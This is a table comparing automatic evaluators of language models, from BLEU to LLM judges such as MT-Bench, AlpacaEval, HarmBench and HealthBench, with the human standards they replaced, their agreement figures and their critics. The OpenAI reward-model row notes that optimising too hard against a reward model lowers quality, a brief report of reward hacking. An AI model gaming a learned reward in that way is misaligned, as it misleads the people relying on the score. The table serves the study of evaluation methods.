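|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, 2002 | Human ratings of translations | It ranked five systems as people did | Yes, but on few systems | Callison-Burch and colleagues; Reiter and Belz |
| OpenAI's reward models, 2019–2020 | Human feedback on each answer in training | They predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller did | Yes | OpenAI's own researchers, who showed that optimising too hard lowers quality |
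| Constitutional AI, 2022 | Human labels for harmlessness | Crowd workers judged the resulting assistant less harmful | Yes | Sharma and colleagues, on AI feedback in general |
| ChatGPT as annotator, 2023 | Crowd workers who label texts | It was about 25 points more accurate than they were | Yes, against trained students | He and colleagues; Baumann and colleagues |
| MT-Bench, 2023 | Human comparisons of chatbots | GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, leaving out ties and inconsistent verdicts | Yes | Chehbouni and colleagues |
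| AlpacaEval, 2023 | Human comparisons for a leaderboard | GPT-4 matched the crowd majority slightly better than one worker did | At first; later by comparison with Arena's ranking | Researchers who measured preference leakage |
| UMBRELA at TREC, 2024 | Paid assessors of search results | It ranked whole systems much as assessors did | Yes, but agreement was weaker among the best systems | Soboroff; Clarke and Dietz |
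| HarmBench, 2024 | People who check answers for harm | It agreed with human labels 93% of the time | Yes, on answers also used to tune its instructions | The team behind *A Coin Flip for Safety* |
| HealthBench, 2025 | Physicians who apply a rubric | It agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other | Yes | Li and colleagues, who questioned such a weak human standard |
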